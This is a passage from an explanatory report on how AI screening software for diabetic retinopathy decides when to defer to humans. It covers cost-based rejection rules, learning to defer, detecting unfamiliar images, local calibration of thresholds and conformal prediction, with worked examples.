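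Studies from Singapore favour combining AI with human graders. Rahmati and colleagues cite a saving of $15 per patient compared with human grading alone. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a 20% reduction in screening costs, which probably comes from the same estimate. Neither figure separates out the cost of ungradable photographs.

At the Thai prices, having human graders read the photographs of all 150 patients in the example would cost roughly 16,800 baht. Compared with referring everyone, it would avoid 24 hospital visits, worth about 12,800 baht, so human review would cost about 4,000 baht more than it saved. Automatic referral looks cheaper here only because three-quarters of the patients never go to the hospital. If 60% attended after any referral, the rate the Thai model assumes for people with a positive result, human review would avoid about 64 visits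 and save about twice what it cost.

### Which policy suits which clinic?

A clinic whose staff can give pupil-dilating drops should usually retake the photograph once or twice, then try again with drops, and send any image the AI still can't grade to a human grader. Young patients are an exception, because they didn't need drops in pilot work for *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*.

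If staff cannot give pupil-dilating drops but graders are available, the photograph should go to a grader after two or three failed retakes. This suits places like England, where trained graders already look at every photograph, and remote areas, where an unnecessary referral can cost a patient a day's pay. The clinic needs graders who do well on poor photographs, and it should check this by examining some of the patients the graders clear.

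Automatic referral is best where the specialist is close by and patients reliably attend, as in a hospital diabetes clinic with an eye department down the corridor. If 90% of patients attended, referring everyone would find 18 of the 20 diseased patients in the example, compared with about 14 for human review and 16 for retakes and drops. It would also require 135 specialist visits, so the department needs the capacity for them. A practice with neither drops nor graders also has to refer, and should book the appointment before the patient leaves.

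When patients are unlikely to return, staff should do as much as possible on the first visit, even if patients have to wait half an hour for the drops to work. The Scottish standards allow clinics to ask people to come back for another photograph, which makes sense in a country with a national register that sends invitations and reminders. Without such a register, many of those patients would never get a second photograph.

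Letting the AI clear patients on poor photographs is hard to justify unless the clinic has no dilating drops, no graders and no specialist that patients can realistically reach. Even then, staff should tell these patients that the photograph was poor and screen them again well before the usual 12 months.

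## How can a model be trained to decide when to defer?

When the software withholds a diagnosis, staff can retake the photograph, use pupil-widening drops or send the image for human review. Developers can train the software to decide when to do this by having it copy human judgements of image quality, compare the expected harm from each possible answer, predict whether a human would do better, or check whether the image resembles its training data. These methods can give different results for the same photograph, and they need very different data.

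### Copying human judgements of quality

The most direct method is a quality classifier, a separate model that predicts whether a human grader would call a photograph gradable. Graders first label a large set of photographs as gradable or ungradable. A neural network learns to reproduce the labels and gives each new photograph a score between 0 and 1. The developer then sets a minimum score, and the software rejects any photograph that falls below it. The labels are fairly cheap to collect because nobody has to find out whether the patients have the disease.

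The classifier learns to be as strict as the graders who label its training images, and graders disagree. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the general ophthalmologist rejected nine times as many cases as the retina specialist. Pooling labels from many graders removes some of the noise, but the score then estimates what share of graders would reject the photograph, and someone still has to decide what share is too high, such as 30% or 60%.

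Training a quality classifier on human labels also gives it no information about the diagnostic model. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* suggests that a network can grade some photographs that are too poor for a human to grade. The classifier would reject those photographs, and it would accept a sharp photograph of a rare disease that was absent from the diagnostic model's training data.

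A developer could instead train the gate on the diagnostic model's mistakes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes how to do this for any existing classifier by training a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each input. In screening, it is hard to find out which diagnoses were wrong. A grader who cannot read a photograph cannot use it to check the software's answer, so the patient needs a better photograph or a full eye examination. Even the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, which had professional photographs for comparison, would have supplied only about 320 such cases, probably too few to train a network.

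### Comparing the costs of the possible answers

A model that outputs a probability of disease can use that probability to decide when to defer. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970. The rule requires numbers for how bad each kind of mistake is and how bad it is to defer.

Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a deferral and 0 for a correct answer. The units are arbitrary and only the ratios matter, so one missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms or 40 deferrals.

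Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Reporting "no disease" is a mistake only if the disease is present, so its expected cost is 20 × *p*. Reporting "disease" is a mistake only if the disease is absent, so its expected cost is 1 × (1 − *p*). Deferring costs 0.5 whatever the truth turns out to be. The software should choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

- "No disease" is cheaper than deferring if 20*p* < 0.5, so the software reports it when *p* is below 0.025.
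- "Disease" is cheaper than deferring if 1 − *p* < 0.5, so the software reports it when *p* is above 0.5.
- Between 0.025 and 0.5, the software defers.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "no disease" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | "No disease" |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 40% | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Defer |
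| 70% | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | "Disease" |

The software defers the patient with a 3% probability of disease, even though that patient is 97% likely to be healthy, and gives a firm answer for the patient at 70%, about whom it is much less sure. A rule that deferred whenever the model was less than 90% confident would do the opposite in both cases. Such a rule makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For that situation, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for deferring and 1 for a mistake, so the software defers when the probability is between 20% and 80%.

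The software should defer fewer patients as the penalty for deferring rises. If deferring only means taking another photograph, with a penalty of perhaps 0.1, the software should defer every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.5% and 90%. If it means a day's travel to a specialist, with a penalty of 0.8, the range shrinks to between 4% and 20%. Above about 0.95, the software should never defer, because one of the two answers always has a lower expected penalty.

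Chow's rule can clear a patient whose photograph is completely black. The image contains no information, so the correct probability of disease is how common it is among patients with such photographs. At the 12.6% found among examined patients in Pittsburgh, the software should defer. But if the rate were only 1.9%, as among newly diagnosed Scottish patients with readable photographs, clearing the patient would have an expected penalty of 0.38, less than the 0.5 for deferring, so the rule would clear the patient. Few screening programmes would accept that. The sensible fix is to base the deferral penalty on the least burdensome useful next step, which here is a retake. With a penalty of 0.1, the software would request another photograph.

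Real networks often do worse than this on bad photographs because they may treat the absence of visible lesions as evidence of health, as the software in Dominica seems to have done. Chow's rule takes the probability as given, so it cannot correct such an error. Small errors also matter when the lower cut-off is 2.5%. If the model gives a probability of 2% to patients whose real risk is 4%, the software clears them at an expected loss of 0.8 per patient, compared with 0.5 for deferring them. Keeping the probabilities accurate in a new clinic is a separate problem.

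### Setting an error rate instead of a cost

Many clinics would struggle to say how many lost days of work are as bad as one missed case. Selective classification avoids this comparison. The developer either sets an acceptable error rate and maximizes the number of patients the software diagnoses without exceeding it, or sets the share of patients it must diagnose and minimizes the errors.

Franc and colleagues proved that these two goals and Chow's have the same best strategy if the true probabilities are known. The software works out the expected loss of its best answer for each case, diagnoses the cases where that loss is below a cut-off, and defers the rest. The goals differ only in how they set the cut-off.

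A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between the share of cases a model diagnoses (its coverage) and the share of those diagnoses that are wrong (its selective risk). To draw one, the developer sorts test cases with known diagnoses by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculates the selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose there are ten cases and the model is wrong about the seventh and the tenth. If it diagnoses only the first six, it makes no errors. At 70% coverage its selective risk is one in seven, or 14%, and at full coverage it is 20%. With perfect ordering, both errors would come last and the model could diagnose eight cases without a mistake.

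Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a point on this curve with a statistical guarantee. Their method finds the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate below a target, after allowing for sampling error. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships. The network got about 6.5% of the pictures wrong when it had to classify all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the pictures and got about 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee covers only new images from the same source as those used to set the cut-off, so it may not hold in a clinic with a different camera.

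Screening programmes should also be careful about how they measure the error on the vertical axis. If 5% of patients have the disease, software that clears everyone has an error rate of only 5%. The curve is more useful if a missed case counts for more than a false alarm, which Franc and colleagues' definition allows.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses why real models fall short of perfect ordering. Some cases are ambiguous, such as retinopathy on the line between mild and moderate. The model may be too simple, the test set may be too small to place the cut-off accurately, or the new data may differ from the old. The model may also give some of its mistakes higher confidence than its correct answers.

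A common response to overconfidence is to rescale all the probabilities, for example by shrinking them towards 50%. Rabanser and Papernot found that this rarely helps a model rank cases by reliability, because it leaves them in almost the same order. A clinic that defers the 20% of cases with the least confident predictions will therefore defer nearly the same patients as before. Methods that use more information about each image, or combine several models, can change the order.

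Rescaling still matters under Chow's rule because the cut-offs are fixed probabilities. Correcting a patient's predicted probability from 2% to 4% moves them across the 2.5% cut-off, even if the ranking of patients doesn't change.

### Predicting whether a human would do better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, but in practice the right penalty depends on who gets the case and how well they handle it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the model to account for how well the human is likely to perform, which they called learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

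The method minimises the errors of the whole system, including those the human makes. For each case, let *r* be 1 if the software defers and 0 if it answers. The loss for that case is:

(1 − *r*) × (cost of the model's answer) + *r* × (cost of the human's answer + cost of asking)

Training searches for the model and deferral rule that minimize the average loss. Each case adds either the model's loss or the human's loss plus a penalty for asking, so the best rule is to defer when the model's expected loss is the larger of the two. If all mistakes are equally bad, this means deferring when the human's probability of being right exceeds the model's by more than the penalty. Madras and colleagues showed that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every image.

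A model might give two patients the same 10% probability of disease, even though one photograph is slightly blurred and the other badly blurred. With the same penalties as before, its best answer for either patient is "disease", which has an expected penalty of 0.90. If deferring always carried a penalty of 0.5, both photographs would go to a human grader.

Suppose asking the grader carries a penalty of 0.1. On the slightly blurred photograph, the grader would catch the disease 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients. On the badly blurred photograph, it would be caught half the time, and the grader would wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients. The clinic could also give drops and retake the photograph, with a penalty of 0.2. The software would then catch 87.5% of disease and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients.

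| Option | Slightly blurred | Badly blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's best answer ("disease") | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask a human grader | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| Give drops and retake | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The model is equally unsure about both photographs, but the grader is the best choice for the slightly blurred one and the worst for the badly blurred one. If the clinic has no drops, it should send the patient with the badly blurred photograph straight to a specialist. Real graders can call a photograph unreadable, which avoids some wrong answers but still takes time and leaves the patient without a diagnosis.

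A human may do better than the model because they have information besides the image. The Thai specialists who reviewed rejected photographs, for example, could also read the patient's medical records. Learning to defer accounts for this because the training data record how often the human was right, whatever information they had. However, the model still has to predict from the image alone whether the human will do well.

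*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choosing both an expert and the extra information to buy for that expert. The system adds the expected errors and fees for each combination and picks the lowest total. It has to choose before the information is available, just as a nurse has to decide on drops before knowing whether they will work. The experiments were not medical, but the structure fits a clinic that can choose between a retake, a grader with the patient's records and a specialist.

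*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a practical way to train a model to decide when to defer. It adds one output to an ordinary classifier, so the network can report "defer" as well as "disease" or "no disease". Each training case trains the network towards the correct diagnosis and, if the human got that case right, towards "defer" as well. Over many cases, the score for "defer" rises on the kinds of image that the human reads well. The network defers when this score is at least as high as the score for its best diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this procedure arrives at the best rule.

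A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then cannot adapt to the human's strengths. In their toy example, the data contain two groups, and the human is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups fails to fit either. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one. They expect the advantage to be greatest when data are scarce or the model is small.

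Specialising in this way is risky in a clinic, because a model that has learned to leave certain eyes to the grader may diagnose them poorly when no grader is available. Many clinics also cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic model, so they would have to train only a router, a second model that decides whether the diagnostic model or the grader handles each case.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a router of this kind using real radiologists' answers, apparently for the first time in medical imaging. The study used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, both with and without AI suggestions. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers to represent one average radiologist. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI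 suggestions 92.3%.

A standard router, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was also right 92.0% of the time, so it did not improve accuracy. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset. When they added a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's suggestions, accuracy rose to 97.5% and the router deferred 38.2% of cases.

The improvement is large, but it is poor evidence that a router can recognise difficult images. The best version did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition. With that input alone, a router cannot tell one X-ray from another and can learn only general rules, such as leaving enlarged hearts to the AI. Adding image features lowered that version's accuracy to between 94.4% and 96.1%.

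Learning to defer also assumes that the human will keep performing as they did in the training data. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring the effect of workload on accuracy. A router that sends every difficult photograph to the same grader could make that grader less accurate than the router predicted. Measuring accuracy on stored images also cannot show how clinicians respond to receiving only the difficult cases.

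### Recognising unfamiliar images

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons to reject an image. Chow's rule deals with ambiguous images, which could plausibly belong to more than one category. An image is novel if the model had little or no training data like it (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). A model can be confidently wrong about novel images, so software needs some other way to detect them.

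One way is to have the model defer on images that differ too much from its training set. Before classifying a photograph, a network converts it into a list of numbers that describe its features. The developer can record these numbers for the training photographs and measure how far a new photograph lies from them, without needing any diagnoses. But this distance is only a rough guide to error. A new camera could increase it for every photograph even if the diagnoses were still correct, and an early haemorrhage could change the numbers very little.

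Another way is to get several answers for the same photograph and see how much they disagree. An ensemble gets them from several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its units on each run. Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered versions of the photograph, such as flipped or rotated copies.

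The average of the runs does not show how much they disagree. If every run gives a 50% probability of disease, the image looks ambiguous in every run. If half of them give 5% and the other half 95%, the average is still 50%, but the network's answer depends on which units happened to be switched off. A standard measure called mutual information separates the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the average answer minus the average uncertainty of the individual answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0 and about 0.71 for these examples, respectively. A high value suggests that the network has not learned enough about this kind of image and that more training data might help, although more data would not settle a truly ambiguous image.

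Running a network several times with dropout does not guarantee a better confidence estimate than the network's ordinary confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the two on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When 60% of images were accepted, the error rate was over 20% with dropout and 10% with the ordinary score.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) compared dropout with test-time augmentation on a network that marks which pixels in a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels. Maganti rated each method by how well its uncertainty score picked out the pixels the network got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Test-time augmentation with six flips and rotations scored 0.881, while 30 runs with dropout scored 0.722 and took three times as long. In the best arrangement, deferring a quarter of the pixels lowered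 the error rate among the rest by about 80%.

The scores also stayed above 0.83 on two other collections of retinal photographs, although the network itself became less accurate. That is more encouraging than the failure of the APTOS-trained model's scores on the DDR collection. However, a clinic has to accept or defer a whole patient, not a quarter of the pixels, and Maganti's headline figures do not show how well the scores would work for that.

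Methods that defer when predictions disagree can fail on blurred photographs. If blur hides every lesion, all the networks in an ensemble may grade the eye as healthy, and a single network may give that same grade even when the photograph is turned upside down. Agreement is a reason to trust the grade only if the networks have learned to recognize photographs in which blur could be hiding lesions.

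### A router for glaucoma screening

Zhan (2026), in *MPD²-Router*, combined most of these methods to decide which glaucoma-screening photographs to send to a human, and to which one. The diagnostic model was trained only on REFUGE, a Chinese collection of retinal photographs, and then kept fixed. For each photograph, the router received the model's output, an uncertainty score, an image-quality score, a measure of how unfamiliar the photograph was, and two measurements of the hollow in the optic disc, which tends to grow in glaucoma. It could keep the model's answer or send the photograph to one of up to 12 human experts, depending on who was available. During training, Zhan set penalties of 2 for a missed case and 1.5 for a false alarm, added a penalty for using each expert, and limited how often the router deferred.

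The test set had 899 photographs from China, India and Singapore. The model alone got 75.5% of them right. With the router, the system got 96.0% right and deferred 43.7%. With a simpler router in the same comparison, which separately predicted whether the model and each expert would be right, the system got 93.7% right and deferred slightly fewer cases.

The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Specificity rose from 72.5% to 97.3%, which cut false alarms from about 211 to 21, but sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 88.7%, which raised missed cases from 9 to 15. Under Zhan's costs, where a missed case is only slightly worse than a false alarm, this is a great improvement. With costs of 20 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for each deferral, the router would have been worse than the model alone, with a total cost of about 517 against 391. The comparison is a little unfair, since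 a router trained on those costs would have behaved differently, but it shows how much the assumed costs matter and how misleading accuracy can be in screening.

Only the Indian photographs, 336 of the 899, came with real decisions by ophthalmologists. For the Chinese photographs, Zhan simulated the experts' decisions from their measurements of the optic disc. For those from Singapore, Zhan used real or simulated decisions about similar-looking photographs with the same true diagnosis. The Indian results are therefore the most informative. Accuracy on those photographs rose from 73.2% to 95.8%, but missed cases also rose, from 4 to 8 out of 51.

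Zhan's figures for India imply that the router learned to keep the model's answer only when it was "no glaucoma". It kept that answer for 171 photographs, three of them wrongly, and sent every positive result to an ophthalmologist, along with some of the negatives. The ophthalmologists corrected most of the false alarms but also dismissed at least four true cases that the model had detected. A clinic could get much of this effect without a router by having someone check all the positives.

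When Zhan also removed the penalty and limit on using experts, the router deferred 96% of cases and was slightly less accurate than the full version. Training without either constraint does little to teach a system when expert help is useful.

### The data that training requires

| Method | What the training data must contain | How often programmes have it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Human judgements of gradability | Often, since graders record them routinely |
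| Chow's rule or selective classification | Confirmed diagnoses, including for poor photographs | Rarely for poor photographs |
| Learning to defer | Confirmed diagnoses, and human decisions on the same photographs | Very rarely |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | The original training photographs, plus some unfamiliar ones to set the cut-off | The developer has the photographs, but cannot foresee every unfamiliar kind |
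| Ensembles and repeated runs | The original training data, plus confirmed diagnoses to set the cut-off | Rarely for poor photographs |

Learning to defer is the most demanding approach because it requires human grades for photographs that the software would normally handle alone. In an autonomous system, nobody reads those photographs. When the software defers, a human reads the photograph, but the clinic often never learns whether the human was right, because many patients have no follow-up examination on record. A clinic may also keep only the final, successful photograph and discard the failed ones, which are the most useful for training.

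Researchers therefore usually simulate the human. Madras and colleagues said real decisions were hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to simulate them, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-rays. Sun and colleagues describe simulation as standard in the field. They found only one suitable public dataset with real readings, and had to simulate the AI-assisted readers when they repeated the experiment on two larger datasets.

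Simulation can test whether a method works in principle. Madras and colleagues made a human unreliable by reversing 30% of the simulated decisions about male patients in a health-insurance dataset, and their model learned to defer fewer of the men's cases and more of the women's. But a real grader's mistakes are probably concentrated in the same blurred photographs that the software cannot grade reliably. A simulation that distributes mistakes at random will overstate the benefit of deferring those photographs to a human.

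A screening programme could collect better data without paying people to read every image. Montreuil and colleagues show, for costly information in general, that a system can learn from a random subset of cases if each case's chance of selection is known and the results are weighted accordingly. The random tenth of negatives in the proposed English arrangement would provide such human decisions, each counted as ten. The programme would also have to keep the rejected photographs and give full eye examinations to a random sample of the patients whose photographs were rejected, including people who would not otherwise have come back.

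## How can the threshold for deferring be set so that it holds in a new clinic?

Screening software turns each photograph into a few numbers. The network in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, for example, gives a score between 0 and 1 for each prediction, including whether the photograph is gradable. Developers usually use stored images to choose the thresholds, which are the scores at which the software clears a patient, refers them or defers. The same thresholds can work badly in a clinic with different cameras or patients.

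### What changes between clinics

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set a separate threshold for each service using mammograms from around 2016. In late 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AI still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had on the old data, so the main problem was the threshold.

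After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The 10% rate was still more than twice the human rate of 4.7%, and well above the team's limit of two percentage points over the human reader. New equipment was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one. These thresholds decided whom to recall, but a deferral threshold applied to the same scores would have the same problem.

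Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, deliberately set the thresholds of three AI systems on Swedish mammograms that differed from the ones the systems were then tested on. When they set the threshold on images from Philips machines and applied it to images from GE machines, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Setting it on GE images and applying it to Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%. A threshold set only on women in their forties more than doubled the false positive rate in the whole screening population.

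The software that processes an image also affects the scores, so knowing the make of camera is not enough. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 British machines and found that processing versions, settings and doses varied between machines and over time. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on the same retinal photographs with and without a contrast-enhancement step. Without that step, the model's agreement with specialists fell from 0.455 to 0.326, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

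In retinal screening, the calibration images also depend on the photographer. The German medical student whose photographs improved so quickly would have taken very different images on the first day than on the fourth.

### When the disease is more common

A threshold may need to move when more of the patients are ill, even if the cameras and photographers are identical. Suppose a model is well calibrated in a programme where 5% of patients have referable disease, so that among patients to whom it gives a 2% probability, 2% have the disease. A hospital diabetes clinic then installs the model, and 15% of its patients have the disease.

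The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

1. In the old programme, the odds before anyone looks at the photograph are 5/95, or 0.053. A 2% probability means odds of 2/98, or 0.020. The photograph has therefore multiplied the odds by 0.39.
2. In the new clinic, the odds before anyone looks at the photograph are 15/85, or 0.176. The same photograph multiplies them by 0.39, which gives 0.068.
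3. Odds of 0.068 are a probability of 6.4%.

With the penalties from the earlier example of Chow's rule, the software should clear patients whose probability of disease is below 2.5%, refer those above 50%, and defer the rest. It should now defer a patient it was right to clear in the old programme.

| Probability the model gives | Real probability in the new clinic | Decision in the old programme | Right decision in the new clinic |
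|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7% | Clear | Clear |
| 1% | 3.3% | Clear | Defer |
| 2% | 6.4% | Clear | Defer |
| 10% | 27% | Defer | Defer |
| 30% | 59% | Defer | Refer |

The clinic can correct the probabilities, or leave them alone and move the cut-offs to 0.76% and 23%. Both give the same decisions.

Whether the threshold has to change depends on the clinic's goal. If the old threshold cleared 4% of the people with disease, it will also clear 4% of them in the new clinic, so a clinic that only wants to keep this miss rate constant can keep the threshold. But out of every 1,000 people screened, the software would now wrongly clear six instead of two, because more of them have the disease. Chow's rule accounts for this increase because it is based on the expected harm to each patient.

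The correction assumes that diseased eyes look the same in both clinics, and that healthy eyes do too, which is rarely quite true. A hospital clinic probably has more disease because its patients have had diabetes for longer, so they are also older and have more cataracts, and their retinopathy may be more advanced and easier to see. The correction is a sensible starting point, but the new clinic still needs to check it against its own patients.

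### Calibrating on local patients

A clinic can set its own threshold in five steps.

1. Staff settle on a camera, a software version, and rules for retakes and pupil-widening drops, since a later change to any of these could shift the scores.
2. They enrol consecutive patients, including those whose photographs the software rejects and those whom nobody manages to photograph. Choosing only good photographs would make the threshold look safer than it is.
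3. They find out who has the disease, using full eye examinations for patients with rejected images. To save money, they can check only a random sample of the patients with accepted photographs, weighted to represent the rest.
4. They recalibrate the probabilities and choose the threshold that meets a stated miss rate, such as clearing no more than 5% of people with referable disease.
5. They apply the threshold, unchanged, to new patients and count the misses and the deferrals. They need both counts because software that defers everyone never misses anything.

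The simplest way to recalibrate is to multiply every patient's odds of disease by the same number, as in the prevalence example. More flexible methods fit a curve to the scores and the observed rates of disease, but they need more data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) suggests at least 200 cases for isotonic regression, one common method.

The image-quality gate also has a threshold. Staff should test it together with the diagnostic threshold, because loosening the gate can raise the miss rate even if the diagnostic threshold stays the same.

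Kelly and colleagues could not follow all these steps because it takes years to learn which women had a cancer that everyone missed. They adjusted the thresholds by recall rate instead. The recall rate quickly shows when a threshold is far too sensitive, but an AI could have the right recall rate and still recall the wrong women.

Local calibration also has limits, because no threshold can correct a model that ranks images badly. Boumeshed and colleagues trained a model on the APTOS photographs and tested it on another public set, Messidor-2. Its sensitivity for referable disease fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. On APTOS, a photograph with referable disease scored higher than one without it about 98% of the time, but on Messidor-2 only 80%. When the researchers reset the cut-offs between grades using Messidor-2's own labels, agreement with the specialists rose only from 0.455 to 0.583, compared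 with 0.873 on APTOS. Different people graded the two sets, so some of the loss may come from disagreement about the grades.

*ORDER-DR* (Sheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model on the same two collections. The average gap between its predicted risk and the observed rate of disease grew from 5 to 16 percentage points. Both studies used only the Messidor-2 photographs that specialists had judged gradable, so ordinary clinic photographs might have produced larger errors.

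### How many patients a clinic needs

Suppose the software clears none of the first 50 people with disease. Its real miss rate could still be 5%, because software that misses one in 20 people with disease has about an 8% chance of missing none of 50.

If the real miss rate is 1%, the chance of no misses among 300 people with disease is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clinic that sees no misses among 300 such people can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. With no misses among *n* people with disease, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

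| Miss rate to rule out | People with disease needed, if none is missed | People to screen at 5% prevalence | People to screen at 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 30 | 600 | 200 |
| 5% or more | 60 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

If the test misses one person with disease, the number of people required rises from 300 to about 475, and with two misses it rises to about 630. The test must also use different people from those used to choose the threshold. Otherwise the clinic could set the threshold just below the score of the lowest-scoring person with disease and report no misses.

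A clinic that screens 20 people a day, with 5% prevalence, would need 300 working days to show a miss rate below 1%. Adding patients from an eye hospital would be faster, but their disease is likely to be more severe and easier to detect, which would make the miss rate look too low. Pooling patients from several clinics with the same camera and rules is better.

A 1% miss rate is also very ambitious. IDx-DR missed about 13% of cases in its 2018 trial, so a similar product would have to defer many more patients to approach 1%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women, which means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

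### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, whatever model produced the scores. The software lists every diagnosis it cannot rule out, instead of always naming one. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for triage. The software clears the patient if the list contains only "healthy", flags the patient if it contains only "disease", and defers if it contains both or neither.

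Suppose a clinic has 99 calibration patients with known diagnoses and wants the list to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

1. For each patient, staff take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A patient with disease to whom the model gave a 70% probability of disease gets an error score of 0.30.
2. They sort the 99 error scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. The position comes from multiplying 90% by the number of patients plus one.
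3. Suppose the 90th score is 0.60. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%.

If a new patient has a 20% probability of disease, the list contains only "healthy", and the software clears them. If the probability is 55%, the list contains both diagnoses, so the software defers.

The guarantee comes from ranking the patients by error score. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a worse model will usually have to defer more patients.

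The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 calibration patients. A clinic has only one set, and with that set the true rate will usually be between 84% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over all new patients, which matters more in screening. At 5% prevalence, software could meet the 90% target while missing every case, simply by labeling every patient healthy.

Li and colleagues found a less extreme version of this with models that predict whether people with lung cancer will die within two years. They applied the models to a new group of 123 patients, 28 of whom died. With one model's original scores, the conformal method sent every patient to human review. After the researchers corrected the scores for the new death rate, it sent only 42.5%, and the share of lists that included the true outcome fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the method now skipped review for 39% of the patients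 who went on to die. A clinic that checked only the overall guarantee and the workload would have judged the correction a success.

### Guarantees for people who have the disease

The usual remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately. To decide whether "disease" belongs on the list, the software uses a threshold set only on calibration patients who have the disease. The software is then guaranteed, on average, to clear no more than the chosen share of people with disease. This guarantee still holds if prevalence changes, as long as diseased eyes still look the same.

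This class-conditional method needs at least nine people with disease to set a 10% miss rate. With fewer, "disease" has to stay on every list, so the software can never clear anyone. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99 people with disease. That is far fewer than the 300 in the table above, but the guarantee is weaker. With 99, the expected miss rate is 1%, and there is a 5% chance that the clinic's threshold misses more than 3% of people with disease.

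Li and colleagues calibrated on 31 patients at a time, about seven of whom died. With separate thresholds, the first model released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to human review. The data were too few to support a threshold that was both safe and useful.

Singh and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 15 tabular datasets, including hospital readmissions, credit-card fraud and faulty lorry parts, but no images. With a target of 90%, the ordinary conformal method included the rarer outcome for only 30.5% of the cases that had it, while the class-conditional method included it for 92.2%. The share of cases deferred rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, and a more cautious version deferred 71.9%.

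The paper also reports that the class-conditional method had a much lower average loss per case than a fixed threshold that never deferred (0.143 versus 0.340), with a penalty of 10 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. However, these averages seem to leave out any penalty for human review, because the most cautious version has an average loss of only 0.021 despite deferring nearly three-quarters of cases. With review included, the class-conditional method has the lower loss only if the penalty for reviewing a case is less than about half the penalty for a false alarm. The comparison also assumes that reviewers are always right, but people grading blurred photographs make mistakes.

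### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction treats every omission from its list of possible grades alike, but missing advanced retinopathy is worse than missing a moderate case. Conformal risk control lets the clinic choose which loss to limit. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues and explains that it can limit any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious.

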